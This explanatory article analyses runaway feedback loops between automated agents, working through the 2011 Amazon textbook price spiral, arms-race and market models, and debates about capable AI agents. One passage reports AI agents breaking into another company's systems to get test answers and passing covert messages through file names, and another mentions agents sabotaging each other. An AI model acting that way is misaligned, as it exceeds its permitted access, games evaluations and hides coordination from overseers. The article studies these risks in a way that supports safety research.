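# Runaway feedback loops between automated agents as accidental conflict

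## How two pricing programs raised a textbook to $23.7 million

Many programs that set prices, trade shares or carry out tasks online react to what other programs have just done. When one program's reaction prompts others to react, and it then reacts to them, a small change can grow with each pass and lead to an outcome that nobody who started the programs intended. Trading programs took part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge and rebound in US share prices. In experiments from 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems with incompatible tasks sabotaged one another, although nobody had told them to fight. Some people fear that automated weapons could do something similar with far worse results. People disagree about how much the older and simpler cases can teach us about capable AI systems, and the disagreement is easier to follow with one simple case worked through in full. The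 usual choice is a book price on Amazon in April 2011.

### Ten days in April

A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's Berkeley laboratory went to Amazon that spring to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, according to *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Solon (2011).

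Eisen first thought this was a joke, but both sellers looked like real businesses. In the past year, customers had left more than 8,000 ratings for one and more than 125,000 for the other. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, and the gap between them had shrunk from over $400,000 to under $5,000. By that evening the more expensive copy was listed at $3,536,675.57. He tracked the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to CNN's report *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011), and worked out each seller's pricing rule. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

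The more expensive copy peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If so, that person was at profnath, because bordeebook's program was still applying its rule. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* noted at the time that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. The old rules could not have produced that figure from the reset prices in any whole number of rounds, so someone had probably changed a rule or a price in the meantime.

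Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who has a copy and wants it to be the cheapest by as little as possible. Bordeebook's is harder to explain, because a seller who always charges more should rarely make a sale. Eisen's preferred explanation, a conjecture, is that bordeebook did not own the book. It had listed a copy on the strength of its better ratings and would buy profnath's if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. The bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) offers a different explanation in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, that some sellers deliberately price above everyone else to suggest that they have a better copy or are a better class of dealer. Sellers without stock do seem to exist. Carlos Bueno found marketplace programs offering his own print-on-demand children's book for $55.63 when the list price was $14.95, and in *How Bots Seized Control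 of My Pricing Strategy* he reasons that they could only have meant to order it from Amazon after a sale. That makes Eisen's guess plausible without confirming it, but the two pricing rules would push the prices up in the same way whatever bordeebook's reason was.

### One round of the loop

Take the price of bordeebook's copy at any moment. Profnath's program multiplies it by 0.9983 to get its own price, and bordeebook's program multiplies the result by 1.270589:

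new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old price = 1.2684 × old price

So each full round adds almost 27%, and after n rounds the price is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. At one round a day, the price doubles about every three days. From $2,198,178, one round gives about $2.79 million and a second gives $3.54 million, within a dollar of the figure Eisen saw that evening. Eight more rounds give $23.7 million, within $50 of the recorded peak, so the two constants account for the whole climb.

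Morris (2020), in *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*, remarks that the programs could have raised the book's price into the billions. Sixteen more rounds would have taken it past $1 billion. Starting from an ordinary price such as $134.97, it would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to pass the $23.7 million peak. If the rules had been the same all along, the programs had probably been running for more than a month before anyone in Eisen's laboratory looked.

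Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's rule would set a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's would set $127.06, and neither price would change after that. According to Eisen, prices run away when two sellers adjust to each other by factors whose product is greater than 1. If the undercut stayed at 0.9983 but the markup were only 1.001, the product would be 0.9993, and the price would fall by about 0.07% a round, taking nearly three years to halve. With that undercut, prices rise only if the markup is above about 1.0017. Nobody at either firm could have known whether prices would rise or fall without knowing the other firm's rule.

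A maximum price in either program would have ended the climb as well. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, its copy would have stopped at that price and bordeebook's at $254.12. If bordeebook had set the same maximum instead, its copy would have stopped at $200 and profnath's at $199.66. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells pricing software to Amazon sellers, told CNN that leaving out such a limit was "a very basic mistake" and that he was surprised it had happened.

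The used copies could also have stopped the prices from rising, but both programs evidently compared only new copies. If profnath's rule had followed the cheapest copy in any condition, the new copies would have settled at about $35.48 and $45.08, because the sellers of the used copies were not adjusting their prices in response to anyone else's.

### The terms, and whether this was a conflict

Both programs were *agents* in the broad sense of programs that act on their own within the task someone has given them. The word covers a one-line pricing rule as well as an AI system that plans and uses tools. Together the two formed a *feedback loop*, a chain of reactions in which what one agent does comes back to it through the responses of others. The *loop gain* is the factor by which a change has grown or shrunk after one full round of reactions. A change grows if the gain is above 1 and dies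 out if it is below 1. Here the gain was 1.2684. A *runaway* is a feedback loop that keeps growing until something outside the agents' reactions to one another stops it. As far as anyone can tell, this one stopped because a person at profnath looked at the price.

*Escalation* means that each side answers the other with a stronger move than the last. The book prices fit this definition only loosely. Both programs raised their price every time, but only bordeebook's rule pushed prices up, which was enough because profnath's rule followed bordeebook's price. By itself, profnath's rule would have lowered prices very slightly.

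*Accidental conflict* is costly mutual harm or obstruction between agents that none of the people behind them intended. The textbook's price was almost certainly an accident, but it is much less clear that there was a conflict. Sellers in a price war cut prices to take customers from each other, but in this episode, which CNN called a robot price war, both prices rose together. Each program used the other's price as an input, and neither rule rewarded getting in the rival's way. If Eisen's conjecture is right, bordeebook depended on profnath, since it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. The sellers' aims were compatible, since one wanted to be slightly cheaper and the other wanted to be comfortably more expensive. Their exact formulas were incompatible because no prices above zero satisfy both at once, so one program or the other always had to change its price.

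The episode did little damage. For some weeks, two sellers offered a book at a price nobody would pay, while a laboratory that wanted a copy could buy a used one for $35.54. The case lacks the hostility and serious losses that a small model of war would need.

Each round of price changes took about a day, and anyone at either firm could have stopped the loop at any time, but nobody was looking. The case therefore counts against the common assumption that such loops are dangerous mainly because they are too fast for people. Greater speed would still have made matters worse. Amazon's rules later let sellers change a price every 20 minutes, and at that rate the 51 rounds from $134.97 to the peak would take 17 hours.

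### How common automated pricing is

If two one-line rules are enough to send a price out of control, it matters how many sellers use such rules. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) made the first careful count in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They recorded the sellers and prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, over roughly three months in late 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They could not see who used pricing software, so they looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked the lowest price among the other sellers, the second lowest, or Amazon's own. To screen out coincidences, they kept only sellers who had changed the price of a product at least 20 times.

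This left 543 sellers, who made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed any price at least 20 times. They offered 513 of the products, or 31%. Lowering the cut-off from 20 price changes to ten raises the count to 918 sellers. The count also leaves out any program that follows some other target or changes prices only occasionally.

The pricing rules that Chen and colleagues saw may be their more interesting finding for price spirals. Some sellers always matched the lowest price. Others priced 15–30% above Amazon, perhaps to cover its commission of around 15%. Amazon itself often charged slightly more than the cheapest rival, a milder form of bordeebook's rule. Both kinds of rule behind the 2011 loop were therefore in everyday use. In one of their examples, though, Amazon dropped its premium once the price passed about $9 and matched the lowest offer above that,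 so its rule added no upward push at high prices.

Sellers have a strong reason to automate their pricing. About 82% of Amazon's sales at the time went through the Buy Box, the panel with the default purchase button, and a low price was the best predictor of which seller Amazon put there. The software has also become cheap. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (2024), Calzolari and Hanspach catalogued 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, most of which can change hundreds or thousands of prices within minutes without human approval. The cheapest tool with published fees in euros cost a small shop €20 a month, and Amazon gives sellers a simple one for free. The survey cites an estimate that software may set prices for over half the sellers on Bol.com, the leading online marketplace for Dutch and Belgian customers.

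A 2017 EU inquiry, cited in Oxera (2020), found that most online retailers used algorithms to track competitors' prices, though not necessarily to respond to them automatically. More recently, *How Algorithms on Amazon "Look to Raise Prices 24/7"*, a commentary in the competition-policy outlet The Sling, describes repricing tools as ubiquitous across platforms. Neither source counts Amazon sellers by the 2016 method, so the current share is uncertain, but it is very likely well above 2.4%.

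### Whether there have been other spirals

Eisen thought his laboratory could not have stumbled on the only example, but there is little good evidence of a second. The most likely candidate is described in *Book price puzzle* (2022), a December post on the linguistics blog Language Log about a book listed at $33,634.25 on Amazon and $17.76 on another site. Readers pointed out that a second copy on the same Amazon listing was 91 cents cheaper, which looks like an undercutting rule, and that a price tracker showed the book at about $11 until November 2020 and at $38,000 in July 2021. Others suggested that a seller had pasted a product code into the price column, or that the book really was a valuable first edition. A day later readers could still find the expensive listing next to a reasonably priced one, but none of them fitted two pricing rules to the price history as Eisen had, and the cause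 remained unresolved.

An absurd price alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Morris lists several ordinary causes. Small sellers who run out of stock may post an outrageous price because it is quicker than taking the listing down, some retailers list one very expensive item to make the others look reasonable, and some things are simply expensive. The fly book is different because the same two ratios recurred in its prices day after day.

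Loops that push prices down are probably more common. Gregory wrote in 2011 that most automated book prices fall as sellers undercut one another, often to a penny, leaving the seller to make money from the shipping charge. Bueno saw a milder version in 2012, when several programs undercut one another on his book until they were below its list price, and Amazon's own price-matching then cut it by 28%, to $10.76. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that firms on an e-commerce marketplace lowered their prices by about 17% when they adopted repricing tools. Some tools now include a "resetting" rule, which regularly raises the price in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted one. These deliberate increases produce repeating cycles instead of an endless climb,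 and the cycles were still fairly rare in Musolff's data.

A loop can also have a gain of exactly 1, so that a change neither grows nor fades. Former Amazon employees told the Wall Street Journal, according to MediaPost, that when Target ended a sale, Amazon and other retailers that had matched the discount would stay at the low price because they were still matching each other. Amazon gave Fortune (2023) a similar reason for its pricing program Project Nessie, saying it was meant to stop price-matching from driving prices unsustainably low. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon used Nessie to raise prices, so Amazon has an interest in defending this explanation.

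Nobody seems to have counted upward runaways, and a count would be difficult. The 2016 study covered best-sellers, which have many more competing sellers than a typical product, whereas the fly book was an obscure title with two new copies. Price ceilings also hide the evidence, because a loop that stops at a $20 ceiling leaves a bottle of hand sanitizer priced at $20, which shoppers would have little reason to record. During the pandemic, a bag of rice on Amazon went from about $10 to $59.99. In The Markup's *Why Am I Paying $60 for That Bag of Rice on Amazon.com?* (2020), Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the 2016 study, asked whether some such prices came from programs that had all raised their prices to their maximums, rather than from shortage, but he had no data to settle the question.

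## Four views of what such cases show

People can draw at least four lessons about capable AI agents from cases like the fly book. The most worrying is that the danger comes from connecting fast programs together, so more capable agents will pose it too. A more hopeful view is that the programs were crude, and that an agent that could see where the exchange was heading would have stopped. A third, sceptical view is that the famous cases prove much less than people suppose. Several recent writers take a fourth view and focus on the rules of the place where agents meet, rather than on the agents themselves.

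### Coupling and speed

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat a group of interacting agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with equations for how each changes over time. If the agents follow fixed rules, as the two booksellers' programs did, only their actions and surroundings change. When agents learn, their rules also change in response to each other, which gives the system more ways to become unstable. For example, Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards, leads a single agent to the best available policy under modest conditions, but several agents with partly conflicting aims can use it and cycle without ever settling. A change that makes one agent better at adapting can therefore make the whole group harder to predict.

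Feedback loops can arise without computers, and Hammond and colleagues mention wars and ecological disasters that resulted from them. They think the Flash Crash stands out for its speed. Because trading firms compete, they use programs that act far faster than the people supervising them, and those people have little time to react when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues therefore think that more fast-moving agents may bring more instability. They also worry that if a vast number of agents are built on a handful of AI models, many of those agents may respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues had already compared possible loops between AI agents to those between trading programs in 2010.

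Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) write in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that such loops are also hard to foresee. One of their examples is "thrashing", in which several programs compete for a computer's memory. The machine keeps swapping their data in and out, which slows the work that would have ended the competition. Every program may be working as its designers intended. Gabriel and colleagues expect many opportunities for such loops among AI assistants, their users and other software, because the conditions that produce them may not be obvious in such a complex system.

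They want researchers to look for dangerous loops early and to build in circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause or limit activity once it crosses a set threshold. They also point out that cooperation may be easier to lose than to regain. A small change in conditions can end cooperation within a group, and reversing that change may not restore it. A pause that came too late might therefore stop the process without restoring cooperation.

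Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, gives a reason to doubt that better engineering will remove the problem. He draws on Charles Perrow's work after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow thought serious accidents were normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system can only infer what is happening inside it. In a tightly coupled system there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so trouble in one part passes straight to the next. Maas argues that many AI systems have both properties and act faster than a reactor does. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each is another part that can fail unnoticed and operators who trust them may take more risks. Competition also pushes firms and armies to deploy systems before testing them properly.

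Maas allows exceptions. When a court uses a program to help with sentencing, people act on the output slowly enough to catch some errors. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, so rivals have a reason to share what they learn from failures. Neither exception applies on a battlefield, where Maas thinks the risk may be especially acute.

The fly book only partly fits this account, because the loop ran one round a day, which left plenty of slack. It supports the narrower claim that a loop can run away even when no part of it malfunctions. Evidence about learning agents was also limited when Hammond and colleagues wrote, because most research on unstable dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learning methods. They knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns more strongly that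 a system with many feedback loops and a large capacity to adapt may develop harmful behaviour that nobody can foresee or control, but this is still a claim about what could happen.

Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from real incidents that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. His main example is a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They left one another messages in file names, and at least one reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. If each agent that joined gave the others more reason to join, this was a feedback loop among highly capable agents, though it produced unwanted cooperation rather than conflict. Anderson does not claim the effect was strong, since the agents that found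 the messages had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

The writers in this camp agree, but they are not independent of one another. The report by Hammond and colleagues shares five authors with the work by Gabriel and colleagues and three with the work by Chan and colleagues. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report.

### Crude programs without limits or foresight

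Eisen remarked in 2011 that the booksellers' programs lacked a "built-in sanity check" on their prices. When bordeebook's copy was priced at $134.97, an agent that had worked out both pricing rules, as Eisen did, could have calculated that the price would reach nearly $170,000 a month later. It would have had good reason to stop following its rival's price, because neither seller gains from a price no customer will pay.

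It may seem that agents with opposed aims would be harder to restrain. But Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that even states on the brink of war nearly always have a settlement available that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost each of them $10. Fighting is then worth $40 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $40. More generally, let the disputed thing be worth 1, let side A win with probability p, and let the costs of fighting be a for side A and b for side B. A peaceful share x for side A is better for both whenever

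p − a < x < p + b

The range of such shares is a + b wide (less if it runs past 0 or 1), so a deal is possible as long as fighting uses up or destroys something either side values. This assumes that the two sides can divide what they dispute and that neither enjoys a gamble.

Eisen's and Fearon's points, though not about AI agents, together make a serious argument for optimism. If runaway exchanges come from programs that cannot foresee their losses, agents that can foresee them should settle early. Hammond and colleagues partly agree, noting that sufficiently robust AI systems could avoid needless escalation better than people do, because they can take in more information, consider more outcomes and judge their own uncertainty more accurately. They also describe a possible advantage for agents that run on the same model. Such an agent may hold back from attacking because it reasons that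 its opponent will probably make the same choice, so attacking would mean being attacked.

Stopping would be harder in a real conflict than in the fly book case, where either bookseller could have stopped without the other and lost nothing. In a fight, the side that stops first may lose whatever the fight was about, so both have to stop together. Fearon gives two reasons why rational parties may fail to do so. One is that each side has private information about its strength and determination, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that there may be a deal both sides prefer to fighting, but neither can trust the other to keep to it later.

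Both obstacles have counterparts among AI agents that work for different firms, and Hammond and colleagues cite Fearon in discussing them. They hope that agents might open themselves to inspection, or bind themselves in ways that others can check, although most of the results are theoretical. An agent that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. Gabriel and colleagues use the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. They conclude that the assistants most useful to their own users will be those that commit fastest and most firmly, and if two agents do this at once, neither can back down. According to Hammond and colleagues, some commitments may be believable only if no person can intervene, so the people who deploy agents would have a reason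 to give up control.

The optimistic case has a further gap, which Fearon mentions in a footnote and sets aside. War can be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population suffers the losses. An AI agent could be in the same position. If its training rewards finishing a task and doesn't penalize wrecking a colleague's work, the agent may lose nothing in a fight that is ruinous for the owners, and more foresight would not make it stop. The optimistic case therefore holds only if agents care about the losses as well as being able to predict them.

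Theorists have disagreed about whether even fully rational parties can get into something very close to a runaway. In his notes, Fearon cites Thomas Schelling's suggestion that each side's fear of a surprise attack could increase the other's until one struck first, and Robert Powell's reply that no such process exists between rational adversaries.

### Weaker evidence than the retelling suggests

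The Flash Crash is the standard example in this literature, but the usual account of it may be wrong. Gabriel and colleagues write that selling fed on itself in a vicious cycle, that many experts blamed trading algorithms, and that only an automatic pause broke the cycle. Hammond and colleagues also present the crash as a feedback loop between trading programs. In the same section, however, they report that later studies found the crash was not caused by the programs of high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. They cite Kirilenko and co-authors (2017) for the view that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

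Both accounts could be true. Every feedback loop needs something to start it, and trading programs could have turned a modest fall into a crash without causing the fall. The argument about coupling depends on how much the programs worsened the fall by reacting to one another. If they mostly passed on selling that came from elsewhere, the best-known example of a runaway feedback loop may not have been one.

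A sceptic can also accept that a loop ran away, as the book prices did, but deny that the programs were in conflict. Trading programs are built to make money, and other traders' losses are at most a by-product. Researchers similarly disagree about whether Wikipedia's maintenance programs are in conflict when they repeatedly undo one another's edits or are doing routine upkeep.

Supporters of the coupling argument may reply that the shortage of clear cases is unsurprising, because price ceilings hide loops that would otherwise have run away and, as Maas warns, people may not recognise a near-accident in an opaque system. Both points are reasonable, but they would explain the shortage equally well if there were little danger, so they are not evidence of danger. However, someone who thinks the older cases, the crash and the fly book, show nothing about conflict still has to explain why AI agents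 sabotaged one another in Anthropic's 2026 experiment.

### The rules of the shared environment

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, begins with a hundred fishing boats. A radio warning of whales persuades 90 captains to turn back, while ten keep fishing and bring home a catch. The cautious captains earn nothing that day, and fewer of them may turn back next time. This is a slow feedback loop, and the captains who give up on caution may fully understand what is happening, but they are responding to conditions that reward the wrong behaviour.

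Law, reputation and custom imperfectly counter such rewards among people. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents have no equivalent yet. They also expect any shared environment to include some agents with different values and some that nobody has tried to make safe, so a well-behaved agent has little assurance about how the others will act. They consider training safe agents essential, but want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, likewise argue that alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and what people want from it, cannot be a property of a model alone and has to include the environment in which it acts.

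In the case of the fly book, this approach shifts attention from the sellers to Amazon. A marketplace rule that blocked any book priced at a thousand times its list price would have ended the climb whatever the two programs did, without either seller's cooperation.

Deciding who should make the rules is harder when no single company runs the environment. Bariach and Law discuss the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people could escape constant strife only by submitting to one ruler. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks a more likely outcome than a single ruler is that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something closer to markets, where different institutions hold different powers. His test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced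 can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

Capable agents may also find ways around the rules. The OpenAI agents that Anderson describes made a message board out of file names, which nobody had designed for communication. Maas's warning about safety devices also applies here, since every new rule is one more thing for the agents to react to.

### Which views fit together

Concern about coupling fits with an interest in rules. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses, returning agents to earlier strategies, and limits on how many agents may interact, all of which are rules of the environment. Optimism about foresight also depends on rules, probably more than it first appears. Fearon's two obstacles are a lack of trustworthy information and a lack of trustworthy promises, and institutions such as auditors and courts exist largely to overcome them. Doubts about the famous cases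 concern the evidence, so they are compatible with any belief about future agents.

The views disagree most about what happens as agents become more capable. The coupling argument implies that the danger remains or grows, because more capable agents adapt more and act faster, while the foresight argument implies that it shrinks. Each may be right in different settings. Foresight should help when an agent can recognise the loop, has time to act, and cares about the losses. It will help much less when competition favours agents that react before working out the consequences. The fly book case cannot settle the disagreement, since a simple price ceiling would have been enough to stop the loop from running away.

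Six questions separate these positions:

1. Does a runaway depend on the agents' ability, or only on how strongly each reacts to the others? If only the strength of the reactions matters, a cleverer agent is safer only if it reacts differently.
2. What caused the Flash Crash? The coupling argument loses its best-known example if trading programs did little more than pass on other people's selling.
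3. What counts as conflict? Hammond and colleagues include any outcome, among agents with partly different aims, that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. The fly book probably qualifies, because both sellers could have asked prices that somebody might pay. It qualifies much less clearly if conflict requires costly harm or obstruction.
4. How do capable agents behave when their tasks collide? Fearon's argument gives them a reason to settle, provided that they bear the costs of fighting.
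5. Do safeguards act in time, and do they stop the exchange or merely interrupt it?
6. Does the pattern extend to armed force? Maas takes seriously the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. States have no marketplace owner above them to impose a pause, but they also have far more to lose than two booksellers, and so more reason to keep people in control.

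## When mutual reactions die out and when they run away

The booksellers' loop gain of 1.2684 depended on one number in each of two rules, not on how clever the programs were. Researchers have also modeled more capable agents mathematically, including firms that always choose their best next move and traders who learn from prices. In these models, whether a disturbance dies out depends on how strongly the agents react, how old their information is, and how many of them react to one another. Ability matters when it changes one of these factors, and it can change them in ways that make a disturbance less likely to die out.

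### An arms race in two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In the notation of Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), his model of an arms race is

rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

rate of change of y = lx − by + h

where x and y are the two sides' levels of arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side arms in response to the other. Arms are also expensive and tiring to keep up, which pulls each side's level down at the rates a and b. The constants g and h stand for grievances that would make a side arm even against an unarmed neighbour, and they are negative if the side is content.

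Let a, b, g and h all equal 1. If neither side reacted to the other, each would settle at 1. If k and l are 0.9, each side adds 0.9 in answer to the other's 1, then 0.81 in answer to that, and so on, and the total comes to 10. The general formula for side x's balance point gives the same answer:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) = 1.9 / 0.19 = 10

If k and l are both 1.1, the formula gives −10, and arms that start from zero grow without limit. After 10 units of time, each side's arms level is 6.3 with the weaker reactions and 17.2 with the stronger ones. After 50 units, the levels are 9.9 and 1,474.

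The two sides settle only if ab is greater than kl, which means the loop gain, kl/ab, must be below 1. The gain is 0.81 in the first case and 1.21 in the second. Because the gain depends on the product of k and l, a side that reacts strongly can still settle if the other reacts weakly. With k = 2 and l = 0.4, for example, the gain is 0.8, and the sides settle at 15 and 7.

Grievances affect where the balance lies but don't appear in the condition for reaching it. Suppose both sides are content, with g and h at −1, but still react at 1.1. The balance point is now unstable, at 10 each. They escalate if both start at 11 and disarm if both start at 9. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connect this case with Richardson's suspicion that much of what people condemn as aggression is "really only defensiveness". This case is also the closest in the model to accidental conflict,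 since neither side wants anything from the other.

The form of the reaction can matter more than its strength. Richardson also considered sides that respond to the gap between them, so that K(y − x) replaces ky. This version always settles, however large K is, because the pressure disappears once the sides are level. He thought it described nations inadequately, since arms races do occur. It is more encouraging for people who write rules for automated agents, because an agent needs no more intelligence to respond to the gap than to respond to its rival's total.

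Richardson tested the original model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He found that growth was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which the total exceeded £195 million. That excess was about £4 million in 1909, then £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million. However, the fit rests on only four data points, and he estimated the £195 million from the same data. Smith adds that pressures inside each country could produce the same curve even if the countries did not react to each other, and that later studies found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow such equations from 1962 until about 1997, when the pattern broke down. The model is therefore more useful for working out what mutual reaction leads to than for forecasting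 a real arms race.

### Acting on old information

Delay can make an otherwise safe reaction dangerous. Suppose an agent tries to hold a quantity at a target by correcting 1.2 times the error each round. If it sees the current error, an error of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. If it sees only the previous round's error, and the error has been 10 for two rounds, the next errors are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5. These swings grow by almost 10% a round on average. With current information, the error dies out as long as each correction is less than twice the error, and a one-round delay halves that limit.

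Delay does the same to an arms race. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let both sides respond to levels of arms as they stood some time τ ago. If the sides are alike, so that a = b and k = l, and would settle without a delay, their condition for settling simplifies to

τ < π / (2(a + k))

With a = 1 and k = 0.9, the longest safe delay is 0.83 units of time, or about ten months if the coefficients are yearly rates. An earlier analysis put the limit three times too high. Past the limit, one side overshoots while the other falls short, then they change places, and the gap widens with each swing. This differs from the case where k is 1.1, in which both sides climb together.

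Delay can make even the rule of closing the gap fail. If K is 1.1, it fails once the delay exceeds about six months, and if K is 10, once the delay exceeds 27 days.

Faster agents create new runaways when they react more quickly to information that is as old as before. Doubling both a and k, for example, halves the longest safe delay. If every reaction and every delay became a thousand times shorter, the same loops would settle or run away as before, but a thousand times sooner. People would then have less time to step in, which is a serious problem. Fresher information helps loops settle, so a faster system can be more stable.

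### More agents with the same skill

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair would be stable. If each reacts at 0.6 to each of the others, with a and g still at 1, any two alone would settle at 2.5. With all three, each country reacts at 1.2 in total, which is more than a, so the arms race never ends.

It might seem that agents who calculate would avoid this, since Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The economist Theocharis published a counterexample in 1960, and Palander reached similar results independently. Their firms all make the same product and must each decide how much to produce. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, set out the model with a price equal to A minus the firms' total output, where A is a constant that measures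 the size of the market. A firm with unit cost c makes the most profit by producing

(A − c − rivals' total output) / 2

Each firm applies this formula perfectly, but to its rivals' output from the previous round. If all n firms produce one unit too much, each sees n − 1 extra units from its rivals, and its best reply is to produce (n − 1)/2 units less than the balance point. The error is therefore multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 each round. In the table, A = 20, c = 0, and every firm starts one unit above the balance point.

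| Firms | Balance point | Multiplier | Output of each firm, round by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.67 | −0.5 | 7.67, 6.17, 6.92, 6.54, 6.73 … |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 6, 4, 6, 4, 6 … |
| 4 | 4 | −1.5 | 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.63, 9.06, 0, 10, 0 … |

Output settles with two firms, swings forever with three, and swings more and more widely with four until it reaches zero. The four firms then alternate between producing 10 units each and producing nothing. When they do produce, their combined 40 units is twice what buyers would take even for free, so no firm earns anything in either round. If each firm produced 4 units, the price would be 4 and each would make a profit of 16.

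The result depends on all the firms moving at once. Liu and colleagues note that the firms reach the balance point if they take turns. Cautious adjustment also helps. *Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (2010) models firms that choose an output between a past one and the best reply. If each firm moves only a fraction s of the way from its last output to the best reply, the multiplier becomes 1 − s(n + 1)/2, and the firms settle as long as s is below 4/(n + 1). Four firms can each move almost 80% of the way, but 99 firms must each move less than 4%. Steps that are easily small enough in a small test may therefore be far too large in a large market.

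Markets with human players seem to be more stable than the theory predicts. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot process*, ran experimental markets with four firms, which should have been explosive, and found no sign of instability. These markets behaved no differently from ones in which built-in inertia should have produced stability. The players evidently weren't just giving the best reply to the last round.

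### What foresight changes

Each of Theocharis's firms expects its rivals to repeat their last moves, and is wrong every time until the market settles. Making the firms better at choosing a response to that prediction would change nothing, because they already do it perfectly.

The market settles if one of the four firms has foresight, even though the other three are as short-sighted as before. This firm knows that the others reply to last round's output, so it works out what they are about to produce and chooses its best reply to that. When they are about to cut back, it produces more, which offsets part of their mistake. Their error is then multiplied by −0.25 each round instead of −1.5. If all four firms start at 5 units, the three short-sighted firms each go to 2.5, 4.38, 3.91 and then 4.02. One firm with foresight is enough to settle a market of up to six firms, but with seven the swings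 persist.

But foresight can also backfire. Suppose all four firms look one step ahead, and each assumes the other three are still short-sighted. When every firm's output is one unit too high, each expects its rivals to drop to 1.5 units below the balance point, and raises its own output to take advantage. Because they all do this, the error is multiplied by 2.25 every round. Each firm's output goes from 5 to 6.25 to 9.06 to 10, and stays there, with the price at zero. These firms make more sophisticated predictions than Theocharis's firms, but the market is worse off in every round. If each firm instead expected the others to reason exactly as it does, the only consistent plan would be for all of them to produce 4 straight away.

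So foresight changes how an agent reacts, which helps if the agent correctly predicts what the others will do. This partly supports the hope that capable agents will stop before a runaway loop does much harm, but they could still fail by treating other agents as simpler than they are.

### Agents that learn

Firms that kept misjudging their rivals would presumably learn from it. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied whether learning leads to a settled outcome. They randomly generated games with many possible actions and fixed payoffs, and simulated players who remember how well each action would have done in the past and choose the better ones more often. The players know their own payoffs and want only to maximise them.

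Two numbers describe such a player. The memory-loss rate α is the share of its accumulated experience it discards each round, and β is how strongly it favours actions with good records. When α is large compared with β, the players settle on a single stable pattern. When α is small compared with β and the players' interests conflict, their choices go round in cycles or become chaotic. Chaotic choices never repeat, and tiny differences at the start lead to quite different paths. In some runs, the probability of choosing a given action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

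A long memory makes things worse because experience adds up. If one action's payoff stays 1 higher than another's, its lead builds up to 1/α, and the player's preference for it depends on β/α. A longer memory therefore makes a player react more strongly to any lasting advantage, much as a larger k does in Richardson's model.

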